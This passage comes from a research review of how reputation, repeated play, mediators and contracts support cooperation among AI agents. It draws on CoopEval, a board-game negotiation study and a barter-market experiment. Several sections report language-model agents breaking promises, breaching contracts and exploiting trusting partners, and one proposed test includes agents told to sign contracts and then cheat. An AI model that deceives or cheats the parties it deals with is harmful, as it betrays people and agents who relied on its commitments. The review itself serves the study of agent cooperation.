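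The most successful agents commit only with partners they trust, cooperate if a commitment is made and cheat if it isn't. In most of the simulations, cooperation was frequent wherever the benefit from a partner's cooperation exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and of the commitment. In the supplier deal, cooperating costs an agent 1 and brings its partner 2, so the commitment would have to cost each agent less than 1.

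The rule about which actions count also solves a problem found in other reputation systems, where an agent that punishes a cheat can look like a cheat itself. In Krellner and Han's model, an agent punishes a distrusted partner by declining to commit, and this doesn't hurt its own reputation even if observers disagree about the partner.

Cooperation still goes through cycles. Observers occasionally make mistakes, so careful agents sometimes turn down an honest partner. Trusting agents, which commit with everyone, don't lose these deals, and they slowly spread. False acceptors can then exploit them, and careful agents replace the false acceptors. With a benefit of 5.5 and a commitment cost of 1, a single trusting agent had a 3.5% chance of taking over a population of careful agents. A single false acceptor that chose its victims by reputation had an 87% chance of taking over a population of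 trusting agents, and a careful agent had a 97% chance of taking over a population of these false acceptors. When the benefit was very large compared with the cost of committing, false acceptors became more common and cooperation declined.

A cheat loses earnings even though no money changes hands after a breach, because agents that distrust it stop committing with it. Suppose a commitment costs each supplier agent 0.2 and observers misread 1% of actions. In a population of careful agents, an honest agent earns about 1.78 per encounter. A false acceptor that also checks reputations earns about 1.02, because hardly any agents will commit with it. Exclusion therefore reduces its earnings by about 0.76 per encounter, nearly four times the platform's fine of 0.2, and the loss lasts as long as its bad reputation.

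Several assumptions make the penalty this large:

- Everyone observes every deal, with only occasional and independent mistakes.
- Everyone knows without error whether the two agents had committed. Krellner and Han did not test what happens if observers miss deals or are wrong about this.
- An agent keeps its reputation and cannot return under a new name.
- Agents use the same strategy long enough for their reputations to settle. The model calculates earnings from long-run reputations, so it leaves out what a cheat gains before others find out.

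The result depends heavily on the last assumption. In its first deal, a false acceptor that everybody still trusts gets 2.8, while an honest agent gets 1.8. The cheater gains 1 at once but loses about 0.8 in every later encounter, so it gains more than it loses unless it expects at least 1.25 further encounters. Agents in the model also start with a good reputation, so the penalty would disappear if they could freely change names.

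## Contracts, mediators and reputation compared in experiments

Agents in evolutionary models follow fixed rules, so if an arrangement such as a contract makes cooperation profitable, some of them will use it correctly. But language models have to work out for themselves what an arrangement changes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well they do this under several arrangements, using the same models and games each time.

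The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. They played each other in every combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions in total. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions.

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the supplier deal. In another, three players chose whether to put 1 into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest money with a second, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. The fourth was the traveler's dilemma, a price-cutting game described below.

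The models played each game without any arrangement and with each of these:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again, and another round follows with probability 0.8. Each model sees the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Partners change every round. In the simple version, a model sees its partner's recent deals. In the detailed version, it also sees the earlier deals of those former partners, and so on.
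- *Mediation.* A player may hand its move to a mediator. The mediator follows a published rule that depends on how many players have delegated.
- *Contracts.* A contract attaches a payment to each action, which the player either receives from the others or pays to them. It applies only if everyone signs.

For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a design. The players then voted, and the game went ahead with the winning proposal.

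### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem mentioned earlier shows that every arrangement except simple reputation can support cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium. With simple reputation, the equilibrium is only a Nash equilibrium, because agents may have no reason to carry out the punishment. In the supplier deal, the arrangements work as follows.

When agents interact repeatedly, one that cheats gains 1 but loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average if its partner retaliates for the three rounds in which the breach remains visible. Reputation works similarly, except that strangers retaliate. They need the detailed histories to tell whether an agent cheated or was punishing a cheat.

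A suitable mediator works on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and cheats on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets a payoff of 2 if the other agent also delegates, 3 if the other works without delegating, and 1 if the other cheats. An agent that cheats gets 1, 3 and 1 in the same three cases. Delegating is therefore never worse than cheating, and no penalty is needed because an agent that has delegated can no longer break its commitment.

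Under a suitable contract, any agent that cheats pays the other a sum t. This is the same fine paid to the victim as in the single-deal case, so working is the dominant strategy if t exceeds 1. The contract in the proof sets the payment higher than anything an agent could gain by deviating.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. All agents can still cheat in every round, refuse to delegate or refuse to sign.

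### Results in mixed populations

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The figures for individual games are published averages converted to this scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pot | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
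| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best on average, mostly because of their results in the common-pot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were barely ahead of mediation and not far ahead of repetition. Repetition did best in the trust game.

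The ranking of the arrangements also changed in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Each player gets 5 if they all hunt together. Average payoffs were 3.67 without an arrangement, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with simple reputation. Contracts helped least because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to reach the better equilibrium even with a contract available. When players only need confidence in each other, a contract may complicate the game more than it helps.

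Tewolde and colleagues then used the replicator dynamics described earlier to let the more successful models spread for 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares. The average payoff rose to 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without an arrangement. They could not run this test for reputation because partners changed every round and the results did not break down into pairings of models.

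Selection removed models that had done well only because others were easy to exploit. In the common-pot game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest earnings in the initial population and the second-lowest in the final one. However, the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it could not show whether an agent built to exploit contracts would spread, as false acceptors do in evolutionary models when the penalty is too small.

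### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but some of these equilibria depend more than others on what an agent expects its partner to do. Under a good contract, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other agent does. The models' contract proposals achieved this (allowing for ties) 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in the common-pot game. When the game is repeated without a contract, an agent has reason to cooperate only if it expects its partner to respond in kind, because cooperating with a partner that always cheats just loses points.

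Voting also helped, because a group needed only one well-designed proposal, and most groups had at least one that every member approved. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B signed the winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediators, which explains much of the gap between contracts and mediators. The gap closed once selection had reduced the share of these two models.

In a summary of the work, Tewolde suggests that "strategic legibility" matters, which is how easily an agent can see what an arrangement changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation system requires the agent to interpret other players' histories and guess how they will interpret its own. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' reasoning under the reputation systems, far more often than in other settings. The detailed reputation system did worse than the simple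 one, although it has the stronger guarantee.

The models also reacted to each other's records in ways that did not support cooperation. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, as they should. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little reward. Making another round more likely did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, average payoffs fell from 1.54 when another round followed with probability 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. Theory predicts that cooperation becomes easier as this probability rises.

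Tewolde cautions that these results compare particular versions of each arrangement. For example, the agents could agree on a contract or a mediator, but had no way to agree on what should count as a bad record. A reputation system with an agreed rule for this might do better.

### Undercutting in the traveler's dilemma

In this version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but a seller that undercuts the other by naming 4 earns 6.

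No price dominates all the others at the outset, so rational players reach the bad outcome only through iterated dominance:

1. Naming 4 is never worse than naming 5, and is better if the other seller names 4 or 5.
2. Once neither seller will name 5, naming 3 is never worse than naming 4.
3. Once neither will name 4, naming 2 is better than naming 3.

The newer models mostly named 2. The published earnings imply that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning always named 2, while GPT-4o did so only about a quarter of the time.

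The same kind of reasoning protects cooperation in the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, so it is encouraging that several models act as if they can complete three steps of it and expect others to do much the same. But the models may have recalled the answer, as with the guessing game discussed earlier. The traveler's dilemma was published in 1994, and neutral labels do not prevent a model from recognising a game. In one published trace, Gemini identified the relabelled prisoner's dilemma as "a classic".

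### Payments that nobody could avoid

An agent that signed a contract in *CoopEval* could still defect, but it could not avoid the payment. In terms of the earlier condition, the detection probability q was 1 and the penalty F had no cap. One contract in the published prompts gives an agent 18 points for one action and takes away 3 for the other, so choosing the wrong action lowers what the agent gets from the contract by 21 points.

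The payments also had to be whole numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from breach is 1, so any contract that favoured cooperation carried a penalty at least equal to the gain, and in the common-pot game the gain is only 0.5. The average of 0.80 therefore comes from contracts with large and certain penalties, and does not show what the same models would do if the penalty for breach were 0.2 or if a signatory could refuse to pay.

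The trust game needed much larger payments. If the first player invests, the second earns 20 by keeping the returns and 10 by sharing them, a gain of 10 from keeping them. For every model except Claude, only 50% to 67% of proposals made cooperation stable in this game. Some of the others may have failed because the payments were too small.

Exact enforcement also holds an agent to a contract that is bad for it. In the common-pot game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. The group earned close to the maximum, so most of Claude's shortfall must have come from payments it had agreed to make. Claude's average varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

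### Why both agents have to sign

Contracts in *CoopEval* took effect only if everyone signed. Each agent could instead make its own binding promise to pay the other. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such one-sided promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the supplier deal, for example, suppose each agent promises to pay the other 1.5 for doing its half of the work. Both then work, the payments cancel and each earns 2. If one agent instead promised only 1.1, the other would still work, because working would earn it 2 + 1.1 − 1.5 = 1.6 and cheating would earn it 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The first agent would then earn 2.4. Both agents therefore have a reason to lower their promises towards 1, where working and cheating would earn each agent the same amount.

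Even this fragile balance disappears if cheating an honest partner earns slightly more, say 3.5 instead of 3. One agent can then promise the other 1.1 for its work and cheat, keeping 2.4. (To make its plan to cheat credible, the first agent can also promise to pay the other a large sum if it doesn't cheat.) The other agent works, because 1.1 is more than the 1 it would get by cheating too. Either agent can do this, so neither will settle for 2. Together they earn at most 4, so no arrangement can give both 2.4.

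A contract that needs both signatures stops agents from undermining the terms before the deal starts, because neither agent can change the terms alone and an agent that refuses to sign ends up with 1 instead of 2. However, requiring both signatures does not make a small penalty any larger.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

A payment for each action is easy to write down in a game with two actions. In Wyse and colleagues' board game, pairs of identical models had to negotiate more complicated terms. Each player crosses a four-by-four board and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Finishing is worth 20 points, and each remaining chip is worth 5.

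Without a contract, players can only make the penalty-free promises described earlier. Each refusal to honour one saves a chip worth 5 points.

Wyse and colleagues compared these promises with three kinds of contract, which the players negotiated before the first move. In the two described earlier, the players agree which squares each will pay for, either in code that a program executes or in natural language that a judge model interprets. In the third, if a player finishes, a program transfers some of that player's points to its partner. Players could make ordinary promises alongside any contract.

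| | Joint score (share of maximum) | Both players finish | Ordinary promises not kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Code-based contract for squares | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract for squares | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Code-based contract for points | 78% | 62% | 30% |

The code-based contract for squares improved results without making the models more reliable. They broke about the same share of their ordinary promises, but made 38% fewer such promises because the program covered many of the moves. The clearest case is Qwen-3-30B, which failed to keep 94% of its promises both with and without the contract. The share of its games in which both copies finished still rose from 26% to 68% with the contract.

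This contract also has a severe penalty, because a player with too few chips to make an agreed transfer scores zero. A player that takes the shortest route using only its own chips ends with 70 points, so failing to provide one chip worth 5 points can lose it 14 times the chip's value. The results show how models cooperate when a program carries out their agreement and failure forfeits the whole score, not when a breach brings only a small loss.

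The natural-language contract did worst on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the code-based contract for squares. The judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, so inaccurate enforcement was not the main problem. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but players needed four chips from each other in total, so most still had to arrange further help. They accepted 0.7 further promises per game under the natural-language contract, compared with 1.4 under the code-based one. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in 94% of cases, compared with 74% under the code-based one. An agreement can therefore reduce cooperation if agents wrongly treat it as complete.

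The points contract changes what a player gains by breaking a promise but does not prevent it from doing so. On some boards, one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs its partner once its own route is secure. Without a contract, such players failed to keep 30% of their promises at these squares. With the points contract, which let a player earn points from its partner's success, they failed to keep 21%. A player due to receive 10 points would lose more by blocking its partner than the 5 it saves, but many of these contracts were one-sided, which may explain why the rate did not fall further. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of the contracts gave points to just one player.

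Most of these figures come from a single game per board and model. Wyse and colleagues list penalties for breaking promises as a subject for future work.

### A mediator in a marketplace

Contracts did less well in Ng and Shen's barter market, where cheats joined from round 51. Besides the fines, courts and sanctions discussed earlier, Ng and Shen tested four arrangements. The table gives the original agents' average earnings.

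| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and seek new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 for a breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |

If both parties to a trade delegated it to the mediator, the exchange went ahead and neither could withhold its goods. Mediation was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. As more cheats arrived, earnings rose under mediation but fell without any arrangement. Agents earned less than half as much under paid sanctions as they did under mediation.

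Ng and Shen conclude that preventing breaches works better than punishing them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite this result in support of their own. They add that a mediator protects the parties only while it is honest, as their experiment with a cheating platform showed. As before, each row of the table comes from a single run.

Agents in this market breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, or 21%, despite a penalty of 6. Each unit of a needed good was worth 3 to the agent that consumed it, so the penalty should have deterred anyone from withholding a single unit. But it was the same for large and small deliveries, so it may have been too low for large contracts. Some of the breaches may also have come from the added cheats, which were designed to ignore penalties.

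Contracts were already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of those cheats arrived. Ng and Shen blame the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing a contract for each trade. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts available and 12,563 without any arrangement. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, one contract covered the whole game.

Contracts also had less to add in this market because the traders already traded profitably without an arrangement. They dealt with the same neighbours repeatedly, remembered who had cheated them and could warn others. Agents in *CoopEval*, by contrast, earned almost nothing from cooperation without an arrangement.

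### Testing small penalties directly

None of these three studies varies the size of the penalty while keeping everything else the same. The contract game in *CoopEval* would be a good starting point for such a test. Researchers could multiply the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by ten, so that whole-number payments could be as small as a tenth of the gain from cheating. They could then set a single penalty for cheating and raise it step by step.

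The earlier proposal to raise the fine in a single supplier deal covers only one arrangement. Using the same models and penalties with several arrangements would show whether an arrangement lowers the penalty that models need, as theory predicts. In the original units, where the gain from breach is 1, the predictions are:

| Arrangement | Smallest penalty that should support cooperation |
|---|---|
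| One deal, every breach penalised | 1 |
| One deal, half of all breaches penalised | 2 |
| A mediator that an agent can abandon at the last moment by paying the penalty | 1 |
| Repeated deals, another following with probability 0.45 | 0.18 |
| One deal in six batches, each checked before the next | 0.17 |

The mediator in the third row would let agents pay a fee to break a commitment that they otherwise could not break. If cooperation under mediation depends on agents being unable to break their commitments, it should collapse when the fee is below 1.

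Experiments with repeated deals need a carefully chosen continuation probability. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but all three are above 0.5, where cooperation can be an equilibrium without any penalty. A small fine should make a difference at 0.45, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium without a penalty.

The population should also include agents instructed to sign every contract and then cheat whenever they would gain from it. Researchers would need to record separately whether agents sign a contract and whether they keep it, because a low penalty could make agents more willing to sign but less likely to comply.
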